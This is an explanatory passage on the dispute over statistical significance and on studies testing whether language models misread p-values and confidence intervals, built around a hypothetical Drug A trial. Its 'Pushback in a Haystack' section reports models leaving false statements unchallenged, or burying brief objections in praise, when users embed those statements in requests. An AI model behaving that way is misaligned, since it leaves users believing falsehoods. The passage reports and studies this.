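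In response to the worry that abandoning statistical significance would lead to anarchy, Amrhein and colleagues note that the journal *Epidemiology* banned it in 1990 and is now a leader in its field. *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* went much further in 2015 and banned p-values, and Greenland and colleagues note that its ban also covers confidence intervals. Under that policy, both Drug A trials would report 52% against 44%, and readers would have to work out from the sample sizes how much weaker the smaller trial's evidence is.

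### A stricter threshold

In 2018, Daniel Benjamin and a large group of colleagues proposed keeping the term "statistically significant" but lowering the p-value threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Researchers would call results between the two thresholds, such as Drug A's p-value of 0.011, "suggestive".

The case for a threshold of 0.005 is that fewer significant results would be false. In Colquhoun's example of 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 100 work, 36% of the significant results were false at a threshold of 0.05 and 80% power. At 0.005 and the same power, researchers would find 80 working drugs and between four and five useless ones, so about 5% of the significant results would be false. But keeping the power at 80% takes about 70% more patients, or roughly 1,030 per group for Drug A instead of 610. If researchers cannot recruit the extra patients, power will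 fall to 50% and they will miss 50 of the 100 working drugs instead of 20.

In *Justify your alpha*, Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018) opposed lowering the threshold, which statisticians call alpha, from 0.05 to 0.005. They doubted the main real-world evidence for the change, a project that repeated published psychology experiments. In that project, 23 of 47 findings with p-values below 0.005 held up, compared with 11 of 45 with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. The test comparing these two rates gives p = 0.015, which is only "suggestive" by Benjamin's own standard. P-hacking would also produce weak results just under 0.05, so it may explain part of the gap, and a lower threshold would simply shift those results to just under the new cutoff.

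Some statisticians instead advise researchers to choose and justify a threshold for each study before collecting data. The right value depends on how serious a false positive or a false negative would be, and could be higher or lower than 0.05. Researchers who experiment on animals, for instance, must weigh the risk of a false positive against the number of animals they use. This approach is close to what Neyman and Pearson intended, but few researchers follow it.

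Benjamin has not changed his view. He told Matthews that his group now uses a threshold of 0.005 by default and that good evidence shows findings that meet this threshold replicate substantially better. Matthews finds that the 0.005 proposal is by far the most widely cited of the recent proposals.

### Keeping the tests

Many readers took the 2019 editorial for official policy because Wasserstein, who co-wrote it, was the Association's executive director. The Association's president, Karen Kafadar, set up a task force to correct this misunderstanding. Its report, which the Association reprinted as *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, defends p-values and significance tests as important tools that researchers should not abandon if they apply and interpret them properly. A 2023 review of trial abstracts, discussed below, still attributes the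 editorial's advice to the Association.

Andrew Gelman, a statistician, served on the 2016 committee and signed the replies to Ioannidis. In *Thoughts on the American Statistical Association President's Task Force Statement* (2021), he judged that the task force had clarified the official position but failed to give useful recommendations.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends tests more fully in *Comments on “The ASA p-value statement 10 years on”* (2026), on her blog Error Statistics. Matthews had written that a p-value cannot help to decide whether a result is a fluke, because the calculation assumes that it is one. Mayo replies that mathematicians routinely assume a claim in order to refute it. She is right that the assumption is no obstacle, and the Association's first principle allows that a small p-value can cast doubt on the null hypothesis. But her analogy is limited, because a proof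 by contradiction ends in something impossible, whereas a small p-value is only improbable if the null hypothesis is true. In Colquhoun's example, 45 of the 900 useless drugs produced significant results. How much a small p-value should make us doubt the null hypothesis depends on how plausible the drug was beforehand.

Mayo's other argument is harder to answer. She asks when anyone could say that an effect has failed to replicate if researchers gave up every threshold. Amrhein and colleagues would say that readers should compare the estimates and combine all the evidence. They accept that doctors sometimes have to make yes-or-no decisions, and want them to do so by weighing costs, benefits and likelihoods. Lakens and colleagues want researchers to use costs and benefits to choose the threshold. So the two camps mostly disagree about whether a published study calls for a yes-or-no decision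 at all.

They differ much less about the phrase. Lakens and colleagues also recommend dropping the label "statistically significant", and Mayo is one of the co-authors.

### What journals print

Wasserstein told Matthews that the 2016 statement, with over 8,000 citations, had made editors more mindful. *Statistical inference and effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* (Stang and Rothman, 2023), which text-mined 385,867 trial abstracts, is less encouraging. Among abstracts that reported any statistical inference, the share using the language of significance was 78.5% in 2010–2014 and 76.6% in 2015–2021. Confidence intervals rose from 20% to 26%, but they had been rising since the mid-1980s. These figures show no apparent change in trend in 2016, although data that end in 2021 would miss a slow one.

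Smaller studies have similar findings. *p‐Values Are Not Evidence*, a review of 130 articles in five journals, counted 806 results from conventional methods and 10 from Bayesian ones. It also found that the use of bare thresholds such as "p < 0.05" fell in two of the five journals between 1999 and 2019. In epidemiology, *Trends in the Distribution of P Values in Epidemiology Journals* shows that the share of p-values just under 0.05 fell between 2000 and 2024. The study's models suggest that rising statistical power explains this decline better than less p-hacking does. Larger studies would increase power even if researchers ignored statisticians' advice.

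Editors' rules are part of the explanation. The biostatistician John Carlin reviewed them in an August 2026 talk, *Tackling dichotomania (p<0.05) and other statistical diseases in pursuit of better science*. *The BMJ* asks authors not to call a non-significant study "negative" and suggests they say which increases and decreases their results are compatible with. But the same guideline recommends the wording "this study found no effect", which is still the no-effect error. Carlin also reproduces correspondence with *JAMA* from 2020. The researchers had reported a risk ratio of 1.05 with an interval from 1.00 to 1.10. An editor asked for a third decimal place in the p-value, and the final version gave an interval from 0.999 to 1.098, p = 0.054, and the words "did not meet statistical significance".

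Carlin's clearest example is a trial of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in patients on ventilators. Patients on the drug had 1.1 more ventilator-free days on average, with p = 0.21 and a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.8. The published conclusion was that simvastatin did not improve clinical outcomes. But the researchers had designed the trial to detect a gain of 2.6 days, which lies inside the interval. The data are somewhat more compatible with no gain than with a gain of 2.6 days (testing 2.6 gives p of about 0.08), but they rule out neither.

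### Compatibility and surprise

Greenland would address such conclusions by changing how people describe the numbers while keeping the calculations the same. Rafi and Greenland (2020) propose two ways to do this in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*.

The *S-value* converts a p-value into coin tosses. Suppose someone tosses a coin s times to check that it is fair, and every toss lands heads. A fair coin does this with probability (1/2)ˢ. Setting that equal to the p-value and solving for s gives

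s = −log₂(p),

which statisticians read as bits of information against the tested hypothesis. A p-value of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, barely more surprising than four heads in a row. Drug A's 0.011 is about 6.5 bits, and the smaller trial's 0.11 is about 3.2.

On this scale, the 0.05 threshold looks much less sharp. P-values of 0.06 and 0.03 differ by one toss, and everything from 0.025 to 0.10 lies within one toss of 0.05. A value such as 6.5 is also hard to mistake for the probability of a hypothesis.

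Rafi and Greenland also call a confidence interval a *compatibility interval*, because it contains the values most compatible with the data if the assumptions hold. Every value inside a 95% interval has less than 4.3 bits of information against it. They dislike the word "confidence" because it can lead people to think there is a 95% probability that the interval contains the true value. The worry dates back to 1934, when Neyman presented the idea and the statistician Arthur Bowley said he was not sure that the "confidence" was not "a confidence trick".

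They also want researchers to test several possible effects and print all the results. Here is such a table for Drug A.

| True advantage tested | 500 per group: p-value | Bits against | 200 per group: p-value | Bits against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.011 | 6.5 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| 4 points | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 8 points | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 points | 0.20 | 2.3 | 0.42 | 1.2 |
| 16 points | 0.011 | 6.5 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
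| 20 points | 0.0001 | 12.8 | 0.016 | 6.0 |

Rafi and Greenland apply the method to a 2017 study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in the child. After one adjustment, the rate of autism diagnoses was 61% higher among exposed children, with a confidence interval for the ratio from 0.997 to 2.59 and p = 0.0505. The researchers reported no association, and the press repeated that conclusion. Rafi and Greenland calculate that the analysis supplies 4.3 bits of information against no association and only 1.4 against a doubling of the rate. They do not claim that the drugs cause autism, since uncontrolled differences between the mothers could explain the whole association.

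Statisticians who recommend the term "compatibility" admit that it is a weak property, since fabricated data are compatible with any result. An S-value also has every fault of the p-value it is calculated from, including any caused by p-hacking. Readers could still treat 4.3 bits as a new cutoff for deciding whether an effect is real.

It is unclear whether readers understand S-values better than p-values. Rafi and Greenland had only informal classroom observations, and they found little evidence that any reform, including their own, improves reporting unless editors enforce it. The Chinese survey and the study of Canadian physicians were both done after the 2016 statement, and misreadings were still the norm in both.

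### Bayesian answers and where they come from

Bayesian statisticians think the reformers are improving the answer to the wrong question. A doctor wants to know the probability that Drug A is better, so Bayesians calculate that. The calculation requires a prior distribution, and four priors that look defensible give very different answers for Drug A.

| Prior opinion | Probability that Drug A is better, 500 per group | 200 per group |
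|---|---|---|
| Every difference equally plausible (a "flat" prior) | 99% | 95% |
| Differences centre on zero and usually stay under 10 points | 98% | 87% |
| 50% chance of exactly no difference, otherwise as in the row above | 83% | 50% |
| 90% chance of exactly no difference, otherwise as in the second row | 37% | 11% |

The second row uses a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The last two rows add a lump of probability at exactly zero, as many Bayesian tests do. Greenland calls putting 50% on zero a massive bias towards the null, even though it looks neutral, because only an infinitely large experiment could justify so much certainty about a single value. His objection is persuasive when comparing two active drugs, which would almost never work exactly equally well. It is weaker for Colquhoun's candidate drugs, many of which may do nothing.

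Even a mild prior can have a large, unnoticed effect on a result. Greenland describes a trial of ivermectin for covid-19 whose investigators called their prior "weakly informative". The comparison of hospital admissions and deaths was based on 61 events, and by his calculation the prior added as much information as about 45 more. He wants Bayesian researchers to report the prior and the result without it.

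### Drug A explained three ways

A statistician who treats tests as decision rules might explain the two trials like this:

> Before the trial, we decided to reject the idea that the drugs are equal if p fell below 0.05. When two drugs really are equal, that rule wrongly rejects the idea 5% of the time. With 500 patients per group, p was 0.011, so we reject it and will act as though Drug A is better. With 200 per group, p was 0.11, so we do not reject it. That result doesn't justify acting as though the drugs are equal, because a trial of that size would miss a true 8-point advantage nearly two times in three.

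A compatibility advocate would leave out the rule:

> In both trials, the recovery rate was 8 percentage points higher on Drug A. If the assumptions hold, the larger trial's data are most compatible with a true advantage between 1.8 and 14.2 points. They give 6.5 bits of information against no difference, about as much as six or seven heads in a row would give against a coin being fair. The smaller trial's data are most compatible with a true effect between a 1.8-point disadvantage and a 17.8-point advantage, and give 3.2 bits against no difference. The trials agree, but the smaller one is less precise.

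A Bayesian who holds the opinion in the table's second row would say:

> We expected drugs like these to differ by less than 10 points, and had no idea which would be better. After the larger trial, we think there is a 98% probability that Drug A is better, probably by about 6 points, with a 95% chance that its advantage is between 0.5 and 11.0. After the smaller trial alone, the probability would be 87% and our best estimate 4 points, with a 95% range from −2.9 to 10.9. Someone with a different starting opinion would get different figures.

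### What an assistant can be marked wrong for

The three statisticians would mark an assistant's sentences about Drug A as follows.

| Sentence | Decision rule | Compatibility | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a 1.1% chance that the drugs are equal" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The smaller trial shows that the drugs are equal" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| "The two trials contradict each other" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
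| "The larger trial's result is statistically significant at 0.05" | Correct | True, but better left out | True, but beside the point |
| "There is a 95% chance that the true advantage is between 1.8 and 14.2 points" | Wrong | Wrong | Correct with a flat prior |
| "The larger trial is reason enough to switch to Drug A" | Yes, if the rule weighed the costs in advance | No, weigh costs and benefits | No, weigh costs and benefits |

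An examiner can safely mark down the first three sentences, since nobody in the dispute defends them. The agreement extends beyond these camps. *Beyond the p Value Dichotomy* reviewed 46 papers and found none that endorsed the p-value alone as a basis for scientific decisions, though people who write about alternatives to p-values are a self-selected group.

The 95% sentence is wrong unless the assistant states the prior that makes it true. The trial doesn't provide enough information to support the last sentence, and a good assistant would ask for what is missing.

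Marking an assistant down merely for writing "statistically significant" would be taking a side in the disagreement among statisticians. So would marking it down for avoiding the phrase, provided it reports the estimate and the interval. But telling a user that the American Statistical Association has retired the phrase is a factual error, because the Association's task force wrote its report to deny that.

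## Can models recognise the standard misreadings?

The simplest way to test an assistant on p-values is to show it a misreading and ask whether it is true. Researchers have used the 25 misreadings listed in a 2016 guide by Greenland and colleagues: 14 about single p-values, four about comparing or predicting p-values, five about confidence intervals and two about power. Greenland and colleagues wrote "No!" after all but the last, to stress that the statement is not even true enough for practical purposes.

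### What is on the list

Many entries are familiar, such as the inverse probability fallacy and the no-effect error. Others involve several studies, such as the belief that if every trial of a drug gives a non-significant result, the trials together support the view that it does nothing. But if five trials each give p = 0.10, Fisher's formula for combining p-values gives 0.01 for all five.

Another misreading on the list is that two studies with the same p-value agree. The trial of Drug A with 500 patients per group and the imaginary one with 128,000 both gave a p-value of 0.011, but the difference was 8 points in the first and half a point in the second. Testing the difference between those two estimates directly gives a p-value of about 0.02. Another is that an interval that excludes zero is more precise than one that includes it. An interval from −5 to 10 includes zero but is less than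 half as wide as one from 5 to 40, which excludes it.

A few entries are harder to mark. One describes the p-value as the chance of getting the observed data under the hypothesis being tested, which is wrong only because it leaves out more extreme results and the other assumptions. Another, "One should always use two-sided p-values", is advice. Two-sided tests count differences in either direction, as the test of Drug A did, and are the default. Greenland and colleagues prefer a one-sided test when the question is whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. A third entry is that a significant result means the hypothesis "is false or should be rejected". Statisticians who treat tests as decision rules would accept "should be rejected", since their rule requires it.

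An assistant could miss one or two of the 25 misreadings and still be a sound guide, unless it accepted that p = 0.01 means the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true.

### Two chatbots in early 2024

In the first of the three tests, reported in *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?*, Rovetta and Mansournia (2024) did not use the list itself but asked ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to explain p-values, confidence intervals and S-values. They printed the answers in full with their own comments. Both chatbots are long out of date, but their answers still show where an explanation goes wrong.

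ChatGPT correctly defined the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis is true. It then said, "in simpler terms", that the p-value is how likely the observed results are under the null hypothesis, which is the nearly right entry on Greenland's list of misreadings. Copilot first described a confidence interval as a range "within which we expect an estimate to fall" when somebody repeats the experiment. This is the mistaken belief that 95% of later estimates land inside the first interval. A few sentences later, it correctly explained that about 95 in 100 such intervals would include the true value. A reader could not have told from the answer which explanation was right.

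The chatbots did worse on S-values. ChatGPT did not recognise the term. When Rovetta and Mansournia asked about "surprisal" instead, it gave the right formula but said that surprisals and p-values are not directly interchangeable, even though each can be calculated from the other. Copilot described surprisal intervals fairly accurately and recommended a paper by Rovetta. When asked to interpret an interval written "4-I = (−5, 5)", however, it said the 4 referred to some event of interest, when it is a number of bits. Effects between −5 and 5 have less than 4 bits of information against them. A surprisal of 4 bits corresponds to a p-value of 1/16, so this is an ordinary 93.75% confidence interval.

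Rovetta and Mansournia concluded that both chatbots were substantially unreliable for teaching the subject. Some of their marking is too harsh. They marked Copilot wrong for saying that larger samples give narrower intervals, and their counterexample compared the numbers from 1 to 50 with the multiples of 10 up to 1,000. The second sample is twice as large and has a far wider interval, but only because its values are about 20 times as spread out. Copilot's statement is correct for two samples from the same population, which is how anyone planning a trial would take it. They also objected whenever a chatbot described rejecting the null hypothesis when the p-value is below a threshold, but statisticians who support such thresholds would accept much of what the chatbots said.

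### The same statements with and without context

Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil (2025), in *Better ask ChatGPT?!*, took 26 statements from Greenland's list, counting 15 about single p-values instead of 14. They tested GPT-4 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 70 billion. They gave each statement to each model under two prompts. One asked only whether the statement was true or false, and the other placed it in the context of null hypothesis significance testing. The results below are counts out of 26.

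| Model | Bare prompt: rejected the statement | Bare prompt: explanation fully correct | With context: rejected the statement | With context: explanation fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 10 | 26 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 14 | 25 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 23 | 18 | 25 | 22 |

On average across the models, context raised correct rejections from 73% to 97% and fully correct explanations from 54% to 85%. The prompt mattered more than the model, since the smallest model with context gave better verdicts and explanations than GPT-4 without it.

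Every statement was false, so a prompt that made a model more suspicious would raise its score even if its understanding had not improved. The explanations are better evidence of understanding, because suspicion alone would not produce a correct one. The smaller Llama's fully correct explanations rose from 10 to 21. It seems the model had already learned much of the material but did not use it when asked the bare question.

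Under the bare prompt, the models rejected 82% of the statements about single p-values, 67% of those about comparisons, 60% of those about intervals (9 of 15 verdicts) and 50% of those about power (3 of 6). The power figure is weak evidence because it comes from only two statements, each judged by three models. Models may well be worse on these topics, since people write far more about what a single p-value means than about what 90% power implies for a particular result, but this experiment is too small to establish this.

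The three models sometimes gave the right verdict with a flawed explanation. With context, they gave 76 correct verdicts and 66 fully correct explanations, so this happened at least 10 times. Under the bare prompt, they gave 57 correct verdicts and 42 fully correct explanations, so it happened at least 15 times, or in about a quarter of the correct verdicts.

### One at a time or all at once

A 2026 preprint, *Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests*, looked more closely at that gap by giving Greenland's 25 statements to six language models through their ordinary user interfaces, as a student or doctor would. One prompt asked for a judgment and a correction, and the other asked only for a label, correct or incorrect. The researchers sent the statements either all in one message or one per message, and repeated the prompts in separate chats.

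The models rejected most of the statements, whether they received them all at once or one at a time. When the statements came all at once, the wrong labels clustered on a few of them, which varied with the model and the prompt. Wrong labels were much rarer when the statements came one at a time, and some models made none. The preprint does not establish the reason for this difference. A model answering 25 questions in one message may spend less text working out each answer, and it may also treat a long list like a school test, where some of the statements are usually true. A user with several questions about a paper is better off asking them separately.

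The researchers then checked the explanations against a list of fallacies drawn up in advance. Answers that correctly rejected a statement often introduced a new error. The most frequent problems were treating the assumptions as an afterthought, interpreting intervals with too much confidence, mixing Fisher's reasoning with Neyman and Pearson's, relying on thresholds by habit, favouring the null hypothesis over other values, and oversimplifying. The researchers concluded that nobody should rely on such explanations for guidance on methods unless an expert has reviewed them.

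That conclusion depends partly on the list of fallacies, which mixes undisputed errors with habits, such as using thresholds, that some statisticians defend. Counting both will give a higher error total than counting only what all statisticians reject, and assistants that explain Drug A the way a decision-rule statistician would will still be marked as making errors.

### A right verdict with a wrong explanation

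Suppose a doctor reads the trial of Drug A with 200 patients per group and asks an assistant whether p = 0.11 means there is an 11% chance that the drugs are equal. The invented answer below combines errors that people and chatbots commonly make.

> No, that is a common misconception. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It is the probability that the difference arose by chance. Since 0.11 is above 0.05, the trial found no difference between Drug A and Drug B. The 95% confidence interval is −1.8 to 17.8 points, so if researchers repeated the trial, there would be a 95% chance of a result in that range.

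The first two sentences are right, and a test that scores only the verdict would give the answer full marks.

The third sentence undoes the correction, because "the difference arose by chance" is another way of stating the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues list this as a separate misreading and add that the common version without the word "alone", as here, is vaguer and just as wrong.

The fourth sentence contains the no-effect error, because the trial did find a difference (52% against 44%). The last sentence contains Copilot's mistake, and the correct average is about 83%.

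The doctor is now worse off. Believing there was an 11% chance that the drugs were equal, and so an 89% chance that they differed, the doctor might reasonably have looked for more evidence on Drug A. Now that the doctor believes the trial found no difference, they will probably forget about it. The first belief came from misusing the p-value, but it was not absurd as an opinion about the drug, since the Bayesian who expected modest differences between such drugs put the probability that Drug A is better at 87% after the same trial.

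A good answer does not need to be much longer.

> No. In this trial, 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B. If the drugs were equally good and the trial's other assumptions held, a difference of 8 points or more in either direction would turn up about 11% of the time. That is not the probability that the drugs are equal, which also depends on what was known about them before the trial. The data fit anything from a slight disadvantage for Drug A to an advantage of about 18 points, so the trial doesn't settle whether one drug is better.

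ChatGPT's 2024 answer went wrong when it moved from the definition to a simpler version, which is where an error is easy to make. Greenland and colleagues write that no interpretation of p-values and confidence intervals is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof, and a helpful assistant is under constant pressure to be simple and intuitive. It is easier for a model to say what a p-value is not, because critics have listed the misreadings so many times. Correctly explaining what it is is harder, and much of the text a model could learn this from contains the errors.

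### Models from 2026

Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4 (2023) and Llama 3.1 (2024). In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) tested 15 models on four statistics exams, from high school to doctoral level, and scored their answers to 73 multiple-choice questions. Grok 4.3 scored highest with 78%, followed by Gemini 3.1 with 77% and GPT-5.4 with 74%. Claude 4.6 scored 69%, and Gemini 2.0 scored lowest with 55%.

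These scores are much lower than the 97% on Greenland's list, but they probably understate what the models can do. The questions covered the whole of introductory statistics, and 24 of them required reading an image. Seven questions on one exam depended on an earlier question that the model never saw. A model that pointed out the missing information scored zero, just like one that guessed wrong. GPT-5 scored 67%, but it gave wrong answers to only 7 of the 73 questions. It reached no conclusion on 14 others and left 3 blank. McGee and colleagues did not report a separate score for p-values or intervals.

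They also write that the models' explanations often look plausible while containing subtle conceptual errors. This agrees with the 2026 preprint, but their experiment did not test whether the explanations were correct. They analysed only which topics the explanations covered and how similar the wording was.

Staudt (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Statistical Software?*, asked seven models to run and interpret one test on a survey of kick scooter use and knee pain among 134 Swiss schoolchildren. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got the top grade for interpretation, and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking got the second-highest. Two small models, Phi 4 and Apertus 8B, also got the top grade, although both had failed to work out how many children were in the survey and the numbers they interpreted did not come from the data.

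Staudt was the only grader, and the study shows how easily the standard misreadings can get into an answer key. Staudt describes the alternative hypothesis as a "statistically significant relationship" between the two variables. Greenland's list includes this mistake, which treats significance as a property of the thing under study rather than of a test result. The 11 grading criteria also left out the size of the difference. Among children who rode scooters, 52% had knee pain, against 30% of those who didn't (p = 0.12 in Staudt's software). An answer that concluded only that there was not enough evidence of an association could therefore earn full marks without mentioning the gap of 22 percentage points.

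### Who supplies the context

Weise and colleagues warn that writing an effective prompt may itself require expertise in statistics. Their better prompt named the framework that the statement belonged to. This probably helped by telling the model to judge the statement by technical definitions rather than everyday English, in which "not significant" does mean something like "small". It may also have steered the model towards the literature in which statisticians criticise these statements. Greenland's guide is widely cited and freely available, so the models' training data may well have included its 25 statements, 24 of which are followed by "No!".

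People who know to mention null hypothesis significance testing are the least likely to need the answer. Someone who has misread a p-value usually doesn't know there is anything to check. They will ask for a paragraph for a patient leaflet and mention in passing that p = 0.011 means a 1.1% chance that Drug A is useless, rather than ask whether it does. Lytsy and colleagues note that tests of people sometimes state a misreading as a general principle and sometimes put it inside a clinical story. The two tests based on Greenland's list gave models only the general principle, which is the easier case if models behave here as they do with other subjects.

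In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington and elsewhere gave seven models, including GPT-5.5, false statements in five languages from school and university subjects such as anatomy and astronomy. Some prompts asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student preparing for an exam or a professor looking for papers asked for help finding material on it. Most of the models objected less often to the students and professors, and overall about a third of the replies to them contained no objection. Nearly 30% of the replies mixed an objection with praise or agreement. These replies averaged 47 lines, and the objection usually took up two or three of them.

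The researchers then had 300 people read such replies and rate the false statements before and after. Among English speakers, 47% of the ratings afterwards described the statement as inaccurate when the reply plainly called it false, compared with 29% when the reply only hinted at a problem. The participants were paid online workers, and a student with an exam coming might read more carefully. None of the statements were about statistics, so the exact rates may not carry over to p-values. But the pattern has turned up elsewhere. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Excels at Spotting Brain Myths*, models judged about 80% of statements about the brain and learning correctly when asked directly, but often left the same myths unchallenged when they appeared inside practical questions. Telling the models to correct false assumptions helped a great deal.

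A company that builds an assistant for doctors could include that instruction in the standing instructions that accompany every question, so users wouldn't have to give it themselves. The Washington researchers tried something simpler. They started each reply with "Wait a minute" and let the model continue. The models then objected to false statements more often, and in English some of them did so as often as when asked directly. They also objected to true statements more often.

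## Do models treat 0.049 and 0.051 as different results?

A model can label the statement "a non-significant result means there is no difference" false and still make that mistake when interpreting a trial. To test for this, researchers give a model a result, ask what it means, and then ask again with only the p-value changed.

The most informative change to a trial is a tiny one that moves the p-value across the 0.05 threshold. If the trial of Drug A had 300 patients per group and the same recovery rates, 52% and 44%, the p-value would be 0.049. With about 295 patients per group, it would be 0.051. These p-values correspond to 4.35 and 4.29 bits of information against the hypothesis that the drugs are equally effective, and the difference is less than a tenth of the information from one coin toss. Treating the two trials as different results because of the threshold is dichotomania.

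The 2019 editorial against the phrase "statistically significant" says researchers are free to treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as "not being categorically different", a passage Stang and Rothman (2024) quote in *Authors’ Reply*. They also acknowledge that their 2023 review wrongly attributed the editorial to the American Statistical Association.

### How researchers answered

*Blinding Us to the Obvious?* (McShane and Gal, 2016) surveyed researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields about an invented study of terminal cancer patients. The patients wrote every day, either about their own blessings or about other people's misfortunes. Those who wrote about blessings lived 8.2 months on average after diagnosis, and the others lived 7.5. Respondents chose the most accurate summary: the blessings group lived longer, the misfortunes group lived longer, the groups did not differ,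 or the results were inconclusive. They saw the study once with p = 0.01 and once with p = 0.27.

Other participants read about a trial in which 52% of patients recovered on Drug A and 44% on Drug B, with a p-value of either 0.01 or 0.26. McShane and Gal asked them whether a new patient from the same population would be more likely to recover on Drug A, and then which drug they would choose.

The review *hypothesis testing and confidence interval Misinterpretations among Psychology researchers and students* gives the figures for the editorial boards of three psychology journals.

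| Board and task | Chose the group that did better, p = 0.01 | Chose it, p = 0.26 or 0.27 | Chose "no difference", p = 0.26 or 0.27 | Chose "inconclusive" or "cannot be determined", p = 0.26 or 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Science* (54 people), describe | 87% | 17% | 37% | 46% |
| *Cognition* (31), predict | 87% | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| *Social Psychological and Personality Science* (33), predict | 88% | 15% | 33% | 52% |

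The two boards that made predictions were less affected by the p-value when they had to pick a drug. At p = 0.26, 20 of the 31 *Cognition* board members still preferred Drug A, although only 11 had predicted that a patient would do better on it. On the other board, 19 of 33 members preferred Drug A, and 5 had predicted that a patient would do better on it.

Describing the cancer study requires no inference, since 8.2 is more than 7.5 whatever the p-value. Critics called the survey question a trick, because people who see a p-value assume they are being asked about patients in general. McShane and Gal replied that they were measuring this reflex. In later surveys they reworded the options, in one case starting each with "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study", and researchers still changed their answers with the p-value. Undergraduates without statistical training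 were less likely to answer incorrectly, according to a passage from the 2016 paper reproduced in *A weapon of math destruction* (2017), a post on the linguistics blog Faculty of Language.

Statisticians did somewhat better than other researchers, but they too tended to sort evidence by whether the p-value was below 0.05. McShane and Gal (2017) found this in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence* by surveying people who had published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

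A p-value of 0.01 is much stronger evidence than one of 0.27, so a reader of the drug trial should be less sure of Drug A at 0.27. McShane and Gal also tested p-values from 0.025 to 0.175 and found that answers depended more on which side of 0.05 the p-value fell than on its size. But they did not ask people to read the same result at 0.049 and at 0.051. The nearest comparison comes from Hoekstra's 2012 study of Dutch doctoral students. By The Research's reading of its chart, average confidence that an effect existed fell by about 14 points between p-values of 0.04 and 0.06, twice the fall between 0.02 and 0.04. In another study in the review, about a fifth of 173 researchers showed a moderate or complete drop in confidence at the threshold. So on average, people's confidence seems to drop noticeably at 0.05 but not collapse.

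### Twelve models, a hundred times each

In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave the same three tasks to 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in August and September 2024. They used ten p-values, including 0.049 and 0.051, and also 0.099 and 0.101 because some researchers use a threshold of 0.10. Language models choose words partly at random, so the researchers ran every combination of model, p-value and wording 100 times, which produced about 144,000 answers. Each prompt ended with an instruction to answer only with the letter of an option.

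The researchers always counted Option A, the group or drug that did better, as correct. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model chose it at p = 0.049 and at p = 0.051. The "describe" column comes from the version without the phrase "Speaking only of the subjects who took part in this particular study".

| Model | Describe | Predict | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 4o | 100 → 94 | 100 → 31 | 100 → 99 |
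| ChatGPT 4o Mini | 100 → 100 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 Turbo | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 1 | 100 → 100 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo | 98 → 97 | 100 → 4 | 100 → 63 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 → 100 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 100 → 100 | 75 → 23 | 71 → 25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 99 |
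| Claude 3 Opus | 100 → 2 | 100 → 0 | 80 → 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The clearest failure is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's description of the cancer study, which only required comparing 8.2 with 7.5. The model was right every time when the p-value was 0.049 and never when it was 0.051. McShane and colleagues do not list it among the models that called the groups equal, so it apparently answered that nobody could determine which group had lived longer. When they put the limiting phrase back, it was right all 100 times at both p-values. The model could evidently compare the two numbers, and without the phrase it was probably answering a question about patients in general.

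The phrase helped several models, though it had not helped human researchers much. At p = 0.101, the 12 models averaged 89% correct descriptions with the phrase and 57% without it.

Most models handled the describe task well near 0.05. Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article from McShane's business school, obscures this by reporting that at 0.049 the models nearly always said the longer-lived group had lived longer, but said so much less often at 0.051. The counts show such a sharp drop in only two of the 12 models. Other errors were more erratic than dichotomous. With the limiting phrase, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 59 times at 0.099 and 100 times at 0.101. Across all the p-values and prompts, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo said 258 times that the group with the longer average survival had lived for less time.

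The models did far worse on prediction. Nine of the 12 gave less than half as many correct answers at p = 0.051 as at p = 0.049, and ChatGPT 4 Turbo went from 100 to 0. ChatGPT 4o Mini and Claude 3 Sonnet still did well at 0.051, but they never chose Drug A at 0.101.

ChatGPT 4 Turbo nevertheless recommended Drug A all 100 times at 0.051 when it had to advise physicians, much like the editors who would not predict that Drug A was better but would still choose it. The models had no "cannot be determined" option in this task, so a model that recommended neither drug had to advise that there was no difference between them. Gemini 1.5 Flash did this all 100 times at 0.051, so its advice to physicians repeated the no-effect error.

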